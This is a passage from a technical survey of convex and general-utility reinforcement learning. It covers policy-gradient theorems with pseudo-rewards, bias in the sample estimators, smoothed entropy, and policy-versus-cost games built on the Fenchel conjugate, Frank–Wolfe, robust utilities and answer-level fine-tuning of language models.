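$$\nabla_\theta F(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\sum_{k=0}^{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\Big],\qquad r=\nabla F(\lambda^{\pi_\theta}).$$

Each pseudo-reward multiplies the terms for all the actions that came before it or at the same time, since any of them may have helped to bring it about. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, use action values instead. With $\lambda(s)=\sum_a\lambda(s,a)$, and with $Q_r$ for the action values of the current policy under the reward $r$, their theorem is

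$$\nabla_\theta F(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})=\sum_{s,a}\lambda^{\pi_\theta}(s)\,Q_r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

They minimise a cost $f$, so in their paper $r$ is a cost and the update subtracts the gradient.

To see that the formulas agree, swap the order of the two sums in the first one. Each action's term is then multiplied by the discounted pseudo-rewards from that time onward, as in REINFORCE, and the ordinary policy gradient theorem turns this into

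$$\sum_{s,a}\lambda^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,Q_r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Since $\lambda(s,a)=\lambda(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ and $\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\pi_\theta$, this equals the formula of Kumar and colleagues.

Their own proof works out the Jacobian directly. Let $\beta(s',a';s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to $(s,a)$ after starting from $(s',a')$. Then

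$$\nabla_\theta\lambda(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}\lambda(s')\,\beta(s',a';s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a'\mid s').$$

In other words, making action $a'$ more likely in state $s'$ greatly changes how often the agent visits $(s,a)$ if the agent is often in $s'$ and $a'$ often leads to $(s,a)$. Multiplying by $r(s,a)$ and summing over all pairs turns $\beta$ into $Q_r$, which completes the proof.

If the parameters are the action probabilities, the derivative with respect to $\pi(a\mid s)$ is $\lambda(s)Q_r(s,a)$. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this version, written as $d(s)Q_r(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$.

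As shown earlier, a general utility has no well-defined value function, but its gradient can still use action values. $Q_r$ is defined for one fixed reward and one policy, and the Bellman equation holds for that pair. After the next gradient step, the reward is different and the old values are out of date.

The two-state process shows how pseudo-rewards in later states affect the gradient. Suppose $\gamma=0.8$, the utility is state entropy, and the policy moves out of state 1 with probability 1/2 and always stays in state 2. It spends one third of its discounted time in state 1. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $d(s)$ is $-\log d(s)-1$, and multiplying by $1-\gamma=0.2$ converts it to a derivative with respect to $\lambda$. The pseudo-rewards are therefore about 0.020 in state 1 and $-0.119$ in state 2. Both actions in state 1 earn the same immediate pseudo-reward, but after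 moving, the agent stays in state 2, which it already occupies more often. Moving therefore has an action value of $-0.456$, compared with $-0.271$ for staying. The state's value under the policy is the average, $-0.364$, so the advantage of moving is about $-0.092$. With 1.667 discounted visits to state 1, the derivative for "move" is $1.667\times0.5\times(-0.092)\approx-0.077$. A gradient step therefore lowers the probability of moving from 1/2 toward the optimal value of 1/4.

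### Estimating the gradient from samples

In practice, the agent knows neither $\lambda$ nor the transition probabilities, so it estimates the gradient in four steps:

1. Run the current policy for $N$ episodes of $H$ steps each.
2. Count the discounted visits to each pair, where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise: $$\widehat\lambda(s,a)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t^{(i)}=s,\ a_t^{(i)}=a\}.$$
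3. Evaluate the pseudo-reward at these counts: $\widehat r=\nabla F(\widehat\lambda)$.
4. Run REINFORCE on these episodes with $\widehat r$ in place of the reward, which gives the gradient estimate $\widehat g$.

The agent then updates $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\widehat g$ and repeats the process. For a linear utility, $\nabla F$ is constant, so the agent can skip the counting and the procedure is REINFORCE.

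Kumar and colleagues also propose an algorithm that updates its estimates of visits and action values after every step, with a bootstrapped rule for the visits. The algorithm doesn't match their theorem, which requires the action values of the current policy. Its update uses the lowest-cost next action, as Q-learning would, so it estimates the values of the best policy for the current pseudo-reward. They report no experiments showing how much this mismatch matters.

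Cutting episodes off after $H$ steps makes the discounted counts too small. Suppose that in the two-state process, with $\gamma=0.8$, the agent stays in state 1 twice, moves, and then stays in state 2 twice. The counts are 1.8 for (1, stay), 0.64 for (1, move) and 0.92 for (2, stay). They add up to 3.36 instead of 5, so about a third of the total is missing. In general, the missing share is $\gamma^H$. Zhang, Ni and colleagues show that, for a fixed $r$, the gradient estimate is off by order $H\gamma^H$. The extra factor of $H$ arises because a late pseudo-reward multiplies the terms for all earlier actions. With a nonlinear utility, the cutoff also changes the pseudo-reward itself, because the agent evaluates $\nabla F$ at the reduced counts. To make the error negligible, they choose $H=2\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 920 steps, and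 the missing share is about 0.0001.

### Bias in the pseudo-reward

Kumar and colleagues expect their algorithm to perform about as well as ordinary policy gradient methods, up to a constant factor. They reason that estimating visits is just estimating an average, which should be no harder than estimating action values. But the agent needs the gradient of $F$ at the true average, and an unbiased estimate of $\lambda$ does not generally give an unbiased estimate of $\nabla F(\lambda)$:

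$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla F(\widehat\lambda)]\ \neq\ \nabla F(\mathbb{E}[\widehat\lambda])\quad\text{in general.}$$

The two sides are equal if $\nabla F$ is linear, as it is for the negative squared distance to an expert's occupancy measure. For entropy, $\nabla F$ contains a logarithm, so the two sides differ.

Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2021) proved in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* that, for a concave function $f(J_1,\dots,J_M)$ of several returns, this bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. The result also applies to occupancy measures. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that each state-action pair can be given its own reward function, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for every other. The $M=|S||A|$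 returns are then exactly the entries of $\lambda$.

The bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ assumes only that the derivatives of $f$ do not change too abruptly. To reduce the bias to $\varepsilon$, an agent that relies on it needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories at every gradient step. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove a better bound, of order $1/n$, for functions whose second derivatives also change gradually. For a single return, a Taylor expansion shows why:

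$$\mathbb{E}[f'(\widehat J)]\approx f'(J)+f''(J)\,\mathbb{E}[\widehat J-J]+\tfrac12f'''(J)\,\mathbb{E}[(\widehat J-J)^2].$$

The middle term is zero because $\widehat J$ is unbiased, apart from the cutoff error. The last term contains the variance of $\widehat J$, which is proportional to $1/n$.

For less smooth functions, Ganesh and Aggarwal use multi-level Monte Carlo, which gives the low bias of a large batch with a fraction of the trajectories on average. The agent draws a random level $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$ and samples $2^q$ trajectories. It computes the derivative of $f$ with a single trajectory, then adds a correction equal to $2^q$ times the difference between the derivative computed with all $2^q$ trajectories and the derivative computed with half of them. If $2^q$ exceeds a limit $B_{\max}$, the agent samples only one trajectory and leaves out the correction.

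On average, the factor $2^q$ cancels the probability $2^{-q}$, and the differences telescope, leaving only the derivative for the largest batch. With $B_{\max}=1024$, the estimator has the same bias as a batch of 1,024 trajectories, but the agent samples only about 10 on average. Its variance is higher, however, of order $\log B_{\max}$ instead of $1/B$ for an ordinary batch of $B$ trajectories.

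### Separate samples and lagged pseudo-rewards

Using the same trajectories for the counts and for REINFORCE adds another kind of bias. A pair that happens to be common in the batch looks overvisited, so its pseudo-reward is too low, and it also gets too much weight in the gradient estimate. In the two-action example, if the agent uses the same five sampled actions for both purposes, the expected estimate is about $-0.148$, while the true gradient is $-0.222$.

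A simple remedy is to use separate samples. Bai and colleagues estimate the derivative of $f$ from one batch and run REINFORCE on another, and Barakat and colleagues do the same with their estimate of the occupancy measure. The errors in the pseudo-reward are then independent of the trajectories it is applied to. The bias from the nonlinearity of $\nabla F$ remains, and the agent has to collect more data.

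Another option is to use a lagged pseudo-reward, computed from the previous iteration's data. Zhang, Ni and colleagues do this within their recursive estimators. Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023) also do it in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, with an algorithm that samples only one trajectory per iteration. A lagged pseudo-reward needs no extra samples, but it corresponds to a slightly older policy. It stays close to the current pseudo-reward if the steps are small and $\nabla F$ changes gradually.

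Reusing the same samples does not prevent convergence, because the error still shrinks as the batch grows. Zhang, Ni and colleagues use one large batch for both purposes whenever they restart their recursive estimator. They prove that the mean squared error from sampling in this batch is at most of order $1/N$.

### Entropy and unvisited states

The infinite slope of entropy at $d=0$ causes a more serious problem, because an agent with few samples will often estimate that $d$ is exactly 0. In the two-action example, five draws miss action 2 with probability $0.8^5\approx0.33$, and action 2's estimated pseudo-reward is then infinite. If the agent reuses the same draws to estimate the gradient, this infinite value is not used, because action 2 does not occur in them. With a separate second batch of five, there is a 22% chance that the first batch misses action 2 and the second contains it,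 which makes the gradient estimate infinite.

The usual solution is to smooth the entropy. Hazan and colleagues add a small constant $\sigma>0$ inside the logarithm:

$$F_\sigma(d)=-\sum_s d(s)\log\big(d(s)+\sigma\big),\qquad \frac{\partial F_\sigma}{\partial d(s)}=-\log\big(d(s)+\sigma\big)-\frac{d(s)}{d(s)+\sigma}.$$

An unvisited state now has a pseudo-reward of $\log(1/\sigma)$, which is large but finite. The smoothed function is still concave.

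Applying the same formula to the two actions with $\sigma=0.1$ changes the exact gradient only slightly, from $-0.222$ to $-0.211$. The estimate from two separate batches of five is now always finite, but it averages $-0.268$, mainly because the agent still overestimates the pseudo-reward of an action it has missed. With 50 draws for the counts, the average is within about 0.005 of the smoothed gradient.

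A smaller $\sigma$ changes the entropy less but makes the pseudo-reward more sensitive to the visit frequencies. Hazan and colleagues show that smoothing changes the entropy by at most $|S|\sigma$, while a change in one visit frequency can change its pseudo-reward by up to $2/\sigma$ times as much. With 1,000 states, $\sigma=10^{-5}$ keeps the entropy error within 0.01, but $2/\sigma$ is then 200,000, so small errors in the counts of rare states can cause large errors in the pseudo-reward. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses the same kind of smoothing for an agent that learns during one continuous run, and sets the constant according to the run's length.

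Other utilities with a logarithm need similar treatment. In an experiment on an 8×8 grid, Zhang, Ni and colleagues maximised $\sum_s\log(\lambda(s)+\sigma)$, which rewards visits to rarely visited states. They set $\sigma=0.125$, which caps every pseudo-reward at 8. Across 10 runs, their algorithm consistently outperformed the method of Hazan and colleagues, which builds a mixture of policies. Their algorithm also used recursive estimators, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from following the gradient directly.

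## Convex reinforcement learning as a game between a policy and a reward

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can still solve convex problems if the reward changes from round to round. In the earlier entropy example, the agent alternated forever between the two worst policies, but the average of their occupancy measures was optimal. Zahavy and colleagues build a general method on this observation by treating the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the reward. They derive the game from the Fenchel conjugate, a tool of convex analysis.

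### The Fenchel conjugate

A convex function never dips below its tangents, so at every point it equals the highest tangent there. One can therefore describe the function by listing its tangents. The Fenchel conjugate is such a list:

$$f^*(y)=\max_x\ \langle x,y\rangle-f(x).$$

The tangent with slope $y$ is then $\langle x,y\rangle-f^*(y)$. For $f(x)=x^2$, the expression $xy-x^2$ is largest at $x=y/2$, so $f^*(y)=y^2/4$. The tangent with slope 2 is therefore $2x-1$, which touches the parabola at $x=1$. Taking the highest tangent at each point recovers the original function:

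$$f(x)=\max_y\ \langle x,y\rangle-f^*(y).$$

For example, at $x=3$, the expression $3y-y^2/4$ reaches its maximum of 9 at $y=6$. For this identity to hold, Nachum and Dai require $f$ to be convex, finite somewhere, never $-\infty$, and lower semi-continuous, which rules out points where $f$ jumps above nearby values.

A concave function is the lowest of its tangents instead. Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, write the conjugate in this mirrored form for bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. Zahavy and colleagues use the convex cost $f=-F$. These are the conjugates of some common costs:

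| Cost $f(d)$ | Conjugate $f^*(y)$ |
|---|---|
| Linear, $\langle c,d\rangle$ | 0 if $y=c$, otherwise $\infty$ |
| Squared distance, $\lVert d-u\rVert^2$ | $\langle u,y\rangle+\lVert y\rVert^2/4$ |
| Distance, $\lVert d-d_E\rVert$ | $\langle d_E,y\rangle$ if $\lVert y\rVert_*\le1$, otherwise $\infty$ |
| KL divergence of $d$ from $p$ | $\log\sum p\,e^{y}$ |

The dual norm $\lVert y\rVert_*$ is the largest value of $\langle x,y\rangle$ over vectors $x$ with $\lVert x\rVert\le1$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

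### From a cost to a game

Let $\mathcal D$ be the polytope of normalised occupancy measures. Writing $f$ as the highest of its tangents gives

$$\min_{d\in\mathcal D}f(d)=\min_{d\in\mathcal D}\max_{y\in\mathcal Y}\ L(d,y),\qquad L(d,y)=\langle y,d\rangle-f^*(y).$$

The policy player chooses $d$ to make $L$ small, and the cost player chooses a cost vector $y$ to make it large. The set $\mathcal Y$ contains the gradients of $f$ on the polytope and their limits. Once $y$ is fixed, the term $f^*(y)$ is constant and $\langle y,d\rangle$ is an expected cost, so the policy player faces a standard reinforcement learning problem with reward $-y$. If $f$ is linear, the cost player has only one choice, and the game is ordinary reinforcement learning.

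Von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the minimum and maximum to be swapped if both sets are convex and compact, and the payoff is convex in the minimising player's variable and concave in the maximising player's. The polytope $\mathcal D$ is convex and compact, and so is $\mathcal Y$ if the gradients of $f$ are bounded. The payoff is linear in $d$, and it is concave in $y$ because $f^*$ is convex, as a maximum of linear functions of $y$. The game therefore has the same value whichever player moves first.

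This doesn't mean that the agent can find the best cost vector and then solve one standard problem. As shown earlier, many policies may be optimal for that fixed reward, including bad ones. Zahavy and colleagues have the players meet repeatedly instead, using an algorithm adapted from Abernethy and Wang (2017). In each round $k$:

1. The cost player chooses $y^k$, using the occupancy measures from earlier rounds.
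2. The policy player runs a reinforcement learning algorithm with reward $-y^k$ and obtains an occupancy measure $d^k$.

After $K$ rounds, the output is the average $\bar d=\frac1K\sum_k d^k$.

A player's average regret is how much worse it did per round than the best single choice it could have made in all $K$ rounds, judged with hindsight. Suppose that the average regret is at most $\epsilon_K$ for the policy player and $\delta_K$ for the cost player. Then

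$$\begin{aligned}f(\bar d)&=\max_y\frac1K\sum_kL(d^k,y)\\&\le\frac1K\sum_kL(d^k,y^k)+\delta_K\\&\le\min_d\frac1K\sum_kL(d,y^k)+\epsilon_K+\delta_K\\&\le\min_d f(d)+\epsilon_K+\delta_K.\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $L$ is linear in $d$, the next two apply the definition of regret, and the last holds because $L(d,y)$ never exceeds $f(d)$. Many learning algorithms have average regret of order $1/\sqrt K$. If both players use one, the value of $f$ at the average $d$ is within $O(1/\sqrt K)$ of the minimum, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

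This algorithm can also run when $f$ is not convex. The conjugate then describes the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds $f$, so the value of the game is only a lower bound on the lowest achievable cost.

### Choosing the two players

The simplest cost player is follow the leader, which picks the cost vector that would have done best against all earlier policies together. Zahavy and colleagues show that this vector is the gradient of $f$ at the average occupancy measure so far, $y^k=\nabla f(\bar d^{\,k-1})$. The policy player therefore maximises the pseudo-reward evaluated at the average occupancy measure of all past policies instead of at that of the latest policy.

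This difference can determine whether the average policy converges to the optimum. Suppose an agent with one state and two actions should choose action 1 with probability 0.7. If it always responds to the gradient at its latest policy, it alternates between the two actions, and its average probability of choosing action 1 stays near 0.5. Follow the leader chooses action 2 only when the running share of action 1 is above 0.7, so the average converges to 0.7.

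Online mirror descent changes the cost vector more gradually than follow the leader, by taking a limited step from the previous vector. Measuring the step by Euclidean distance gives gradient ascent, while measuring it by relative entropy gives multiplicative weights, which multiplies each entry by a factor that depends on its recent performance. Limiting the step helps if $f$ has kinks, as a norm does, because follow the leader can then jump between extreme cost vectors. Under suitable conditions, both methods have average regret of order $1/\sqrt K$, and follow the leader can reach roughly $1/K$ in favourable cases.

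The simplest choice for the policy player is a best response, a policy that is optimal for the current reward. Its average regret is never positive, because the policy player sees $y^k$ before it moves. In practice, the policy player has to learn from data, so its best response is only approximate. It can also run a low-regret learner, which updates the policy once per round without finding an optimal policy for each reward.

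### An example with two actions

Return to the process with one state and two actions, and let the cost be $f(d)=\lVert d-(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)\rVert^2$. Always taking the same action costs $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. With follow the leader and best responses, and with action 1 chosen whenever the rewards are equal, the game proceeds as follows:

| Round | Rewards of actions 1 and 2 | Action | Average $\bar d$ | Cost of $\bar d$ |
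|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | 2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | 0.056 |
| 4 | −1/3, 1/3 | 2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 1 | (3/5, 2/5) | 0.02 |

After an odd number $K$ of rounds, action 1 has been chosen one more time than the other action, so each entry of the average is off by $1/(2K)$ and the cost is $1/(2K^2)$. The individual policies never improve. In round 1,001 the policy player still chooses a policy with cost 1/2, while the average has a cost of about $5\times10^{-7}$.

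After 100 rounds, the actual error is 0, but the regret bound is much looser. The policy player's regret is 0 and the cost player's average regret is about 0.036, so the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.036.

Because the guarantee covers only the average, an agent that keeps its last policy may end up with one of the worst. One remedy is a mixture policy of all $K$ policies. The other is to recover a single policy from the average occupancy measure by the usual formula:

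$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_k d^k(s)\,\pi^k(a\mid s)}{\sum_k d^k(s)}.$$

The single policy weights each policy's action probabilities by how often that policy visits the state, so it requires an estimate of how often each one visits every state. The mixture policy requires storing every policy, which takes a lot of memory if each is a large neural network. In the example, the single policy tosses a fair coin at every step.

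### How much data the game needs

Zahavy and colleagues count individual steps in the environment and measure occupancy by long-run averages instead of discounting. Finding a policy within $\epsilon_k$ of optimal for one fixed reward takes on the order of $1/\epsilon_k^2$ samples. How accurate the approximate best responses should be depends on the cost player:

- If the cost player's average regret is of order $1/K$, about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds are enough. With accuracy $\epsilon_k=1/k$, round $k$ takes about $k^2$ samples, and the total is of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$.
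- If its average regret is of order $1/\sqrt K$, the game needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. With $\epsilon_k=1/\sqrt k$, round $k$ takes about $k$ samples, and the total is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

These totals omit logarithmic factors. They also grow with the number of state-action pairs and with the square of the mixing time, which is how long it takes until the distribution over states barely depends on the starting state.

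A low-regret learner can reduce the total. The UCRL2 algorithm tracks all transition probabilities consistent with the data and acts as if the most favourable ones were true. Zahavy and colleagues adapt it to a known but changing reward and derive a bound of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as in standard reinforcement learning.

This bound assumes that the cost player receives each policy's true occupancy measure. If the agent has to estimate each one from fresh trajectories, the total rises to $\varepsilon^{-3}$ again. Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that using all past data to learn the transition probabilities would restore $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

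The proof is also only a sketch, and it has a gap. It lets the agent recompute its policy after every step and bounds the shortfall in the reward the agent actually collects. But if the reward in a two-state process is always 1 in the state where the agent is not and 0 where it is, the agent never collects any reward, although each of these rewards, held fixed, would allow an average of 1 per step. The results that Zahavy and colleagues cite for episodes of fixed length avoid this problem because each policy runs for a whole episode.

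### An experiment with a deep learning agent

Zahavy and colleagues also tried the game with Impala, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from many copies of the agent acting in parallel. The task was Deep Sea, in which only one sequence of actions leads to the sole positive reward. The agent had to maximise its reward while keeping the entropy of its occupancy measure to at least half its maximum. The follow-the-leader algorithm set the costs using counts of state visits.

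Impala did poorly without the constraint. With it, Impala did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, which trains an ensemble of networks to estimate its uncertainty. This surprised Zahavy and colleagues because their agent had no such mechanism. A likely explanation is that the constraint rewards the agent for visiting rare states, which in Deep Sea lie on the way to the goal. The experiment was a proof of concept with an untuned agent, in an environment small enough to count visits to each state.

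### Existing methods as cases of the game

In apprenticeship learning, the agent imitates an expert without knowing the expert's reward. If the cost is $\lVert d-d_E\rVert$, the table of conjugates gives the game

$$\min_{d\in\mathcal D}\ \max_{\lVert y\rVert_*\le1}\ \langle y,\,d-d_E\rangle.$$

The cost player chooses the costs that maximize the expert's advantage over the agent, and the policy player then improves under those costs. If the distance is the largest difference in any single entry, using multiplicative weights and best responses gives an algorithm that Syed and Schapire published in 2008. With squared Euclidean distance and follow the leader, the reward is proportional to $d_E-\bar d$, so it is higher where the agent has been less often than the expert. This is the "projection" algorithm that Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2004.

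The imitation method GAIL trains a discriminator to classify states as the agent's or the expert's. Zahavy and colleagues derive the discriminator's role from follow the leader. For their KL-based loss, the gradient at a state is, up to constants, the logarithm of the probability that a visit to that state came from the agent rather than the expert. The agent therefore receives less reward in states where this probability is higher.

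The same calculation produces the reward in DIAYN. The reward for skill $z$ in state $s$ is $\log p(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$, where $p(z\mid s)$ is the probability that an agent in $s$ is running that skill. With two equally likely skills, a state that skill 1 visits nine times as often as skill 2 gives skill 1 a reward of $\log0.9-\log0.5\approx0.59$. A state that both visit equally often gives a reward of zero. But DIAYN's problem is not convex, so the regret theorem doesn't guarantee that DIAYN finds the best set of skills.

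Constrained problems lead to primal-dual methods, in which the cost player controls the price of breaking a constraint. To maximise $\langle r,\lambda\rangle$ subject to $\langle c,\lambda\rangle\le C$, the agent maximises the return for the reward $r-\mu c$. The price $\mu\ge0$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below:

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \mu+\alpha(\langle c,\lambda\rangle-C)\big).$$

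In the earlier two-state example, state 2 gives a reward of 1 per step, and the constraint allows at most 2.5 discounted visits there. A penalty of $\mu$ per visit reduces this reward to $1-\mu$, so the best response makes 4 discounted visits if $\mu<1$ and none if $\mu>1$. The penalty rises by $1.5\alpha$ after a round with 4 visits and falls by $2.5\alpha$ after a round with none, so it oscillates around 1. In the long run, the agent goes to state 2 in five out of eight rounds, which gives exactly 2.5 visits on average, but its policy violates the constraint in each of those five rounds.

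Zahavy and colleagues extend this to convex constraints $g_i(d)\le0$. They also write each $g_i$ as a maximum over linear functions, so the Lagrangian contains products of a multiplier $\mu_i$ and a cost vector $v_i$ and is not jointly concave in the two. Treating the product $\mu_iv_i$ as a single new variable restores concavity. The policy player still maximizes an ordinary reward, and mirror descent can update all the cost player's variables. Follow the leader is harder to use with constraints, because the best multiplier for a violated constraint is infinite.

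### The Frank–Wolfe method

Combining follow the leader with best responses gives the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for optimising a smooth function over a convex set. Each step moves toward the point in the set that optimises the function's linear approximation at the current point. When the set is the polytope of occupancy measures, finding that point is a standard reinforcement learning problem. Agrawal and Devanur used Frank–Wolfe for bandits in 2014, and Hazan and colleagues later applied it to entropy maximisation in decision processes.

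Hazan and colleagues' algorithm maintains a mixture policy. In each round, it estimates the mixture's state distribution, uses the gradient of the utility there as the reward, and finds a nearly optimal policy for that reward. It then adds this policy to the mixture with a fixed weight $\eta$ and multiplies all the older weights by $1-\eta$. Because a concave function lies below its tangents, the step gains at least $\eta$ times the current shortfall, apart from errors. The shortfall therefore obeys

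$$\text{gap}_{t+1}\le(1-\eta)\,\text{gap}_t+\eta\,(2\beta\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1+\eta\beta),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error in the state distribution, $\varepsilon_1$ is the error in planning, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient changes. With suitable settings, the algorithm needs on the order of $(\beta/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, whatever the number of states.

Entropy needs smoothing, which makes $\beta$ proportional to $|S|/\varepsilon$. The guarantee then requires about $400\,|S|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With 100 states and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 25 million rounds, each of which requires solving a planning problem.

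In an unknown environment, the agent also has to explore. Hazan and colleagues assign the maximum reward to any state where the agent has not tried every action often enough, so that planning leads it there. The agent reuses its transition counts in every round but estimates the state distribution anew each time. In total, it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ episodes for a smooth utility, though the bound for entropy includes a term of order $|S|^3/\varepsilon^6$ that comes from these repeated estimates.

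Hazan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a pendulum, and a four-legged robot called Ant. They divided the first two state spaces into grids of $10\times9$ and $8\times8$ cells and reduced Ant's 29 dimensions to 7 before counting visits. They used neural network agents for planning. The reward came from a related objective, the KL divergence of the uniform distribution from the agent's own, which penalises neglected states more heavily than entropy does. Entropy rose steadily in all three tasks, and Ant reached more distinct locations as the mixture grew. The only baseline was an agent that acts at random, so the results do not show how the method compares with other ways of exploring.

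One faster variant of the method, "fully corrective" Frank–Wolfe, recomputes the best weights for all stored policies in every round. In the two-action example, it finds the exact optimum once it has stored both actions. Zahavy and colleagues note that its error shrinks by a constant factor per round when costs are smooth and strongly convex, and that it is equivalent to a second algorithm by Abbeel and Ng. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) runs Frank–Wolfe updates with $N$ agents at once and derives a rate that improves by a factor of $1/N$, assuming each agent can use a nearly optimal planner.

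### A population instead of an opponent

Geist and colleagues proposed a different game in 2021. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek explain it in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) as a mean-field game, which has so many agents that no single one affects the overall distribution $d$. Each agent's reward is $\nabla F(d)$, which depends on what the others do. If $F$ is entropy, crowded states give less reward than empty ones. At an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy. Geist and colleagues proved that the equilibria are exactly the solutions of the original problem.

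The exploitability of a policy is the most that a single agent could gain by deviating while everyone else continues to follow it:

$$\phi(\pi)=\max_{d'\in\mathcal D}\langle d',\nabla F(d^\pi)\rangle-\langle d^\pi,\nabla F(d^\pi)\rangle.$$

Exploitability is zero exactly when the policy is optimal. Since $F$ lies below its tangents, exploitability is an upper bound on how far the policy's utility falls short of the optimum. An agent can therefore check how good its current policy is by solving one standard reinforcement learning problem, without knowing the optimum. In the two-action example, the average after three rounds, (2/3, 1/3), has an exploitability of 0.44 and a true shortfall of 0.056.

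Çelikok and colleagues use the equilibrium condition to infer goals from behaviour. In their example, a ship's captain who is prone to mistakes prefers port A but sails to port B because the route there leaves more room for error. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal, would rule out the captain's true preferences. They instead look for rewards that depend on $d$ and give the observed policy zero exploitability.

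### Robustness to the wrong utility

In the games so far, the designer knows the utility, and the cost player is only a device for optimising it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, use an opponent to represent real uncertainty about the objective. They minimise a cost $f_\xi$ whose parameters $\xi$ may lie anywhere in a set $\Xi$, such as a ball around the designer's best estimate:

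$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\xi\in\Xi}\ f_\xi(\lambda^{\pi_\theta}).$$

If $\xi$ is a reward function and $f_\xi$ the negative return, this is reinforcement learning with an uncertain reward. If $\xi$ is a vector of Lagrange multipliers, it is a constrained problem, provided that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint and $\Xi$ contains the optimal multipliers.

The first algorithm takes several gradient steps to find the worst $\xi$ for the current policy, then one step to improve the policy. If $f_\xi$ is strongly concave in $\xi$, the worst-case cost is a smooth function of $\theta$. The average squared norm of its gradient then falls as $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ policy updates, as long as the errors from sampling and from the search for the worst $\xi$ become negligible. The resulting policy is nearly stationary but not necessarily nearly optimal, because the algorithm optimizes over $\theta$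 rather than the occupancy measure.

Strong concavity can easily fail. Suppose the agent explores a space of features, and the features at deployment differ from the training features by an unknown linear transformation. The cost then depends on the square of that transformation and is generally not concave in it. The worst-case $\xi$ may jump as the policy changes, and simple gradient steps can cycle.

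Liu and colleagues' second algorithm adds quadratic penalties that keep both players near their previous positions. It also uses extragradient steps, in which each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to step from the original position. For the payoff $xy$, where one player minimises over $x$ and the other maximises over $y$, each ordinary simultaneous step of size 0.5 increases the distance from the equilibrium by 12%, while an extragradient step reduces it by 10%. Liu and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point at rate $\log K/K$, assuming that, from every position, the players' combined gradient step never points away from some fixed solution.

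One experiment tested the first algorithm by fine-tuning Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, to be helpful while limiting unsafe answers. Another tested the second algorithm on a small synthetic exploration problem. The objective fell and then levelled off in both. The language model's objective is linear in $\xi$, so it doesn't satisfy the strong concavity that the first theorem requires. The experiments also measured only convergence, not whether the trained policies do better than ordinary ones when the utility changes.

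### Fine-tuning language models on their answers

A language model that solves a mathematics problem writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. Often only the answer matters, and a great many different texts lead to the same one. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, consider objectives that depend on the distribution of answers. Let $\pi$ be the model's distribution over texts for a given prompt, $\nu_\pi$ the resulting distribution over answers, and $\pi_0$ the original model. They minimise

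$$\mathcal R(\nu_\pi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is convex. If one treats a whole text as a single action, this is convex reinforcement learning in a process with one state and an enormous number of actions.

Computing the probability of an answer is hard because it requires summing over every text that leads to it. Applying the Fenchel conjugate to $\mathcal R$ replaces this sum with a second player, which chooses a target distribution $q$ over answers. For a fixed $q$, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to its probability under $\pi_0$ times $q$ of its answer. This policy solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $\beta\log q$ and a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$.

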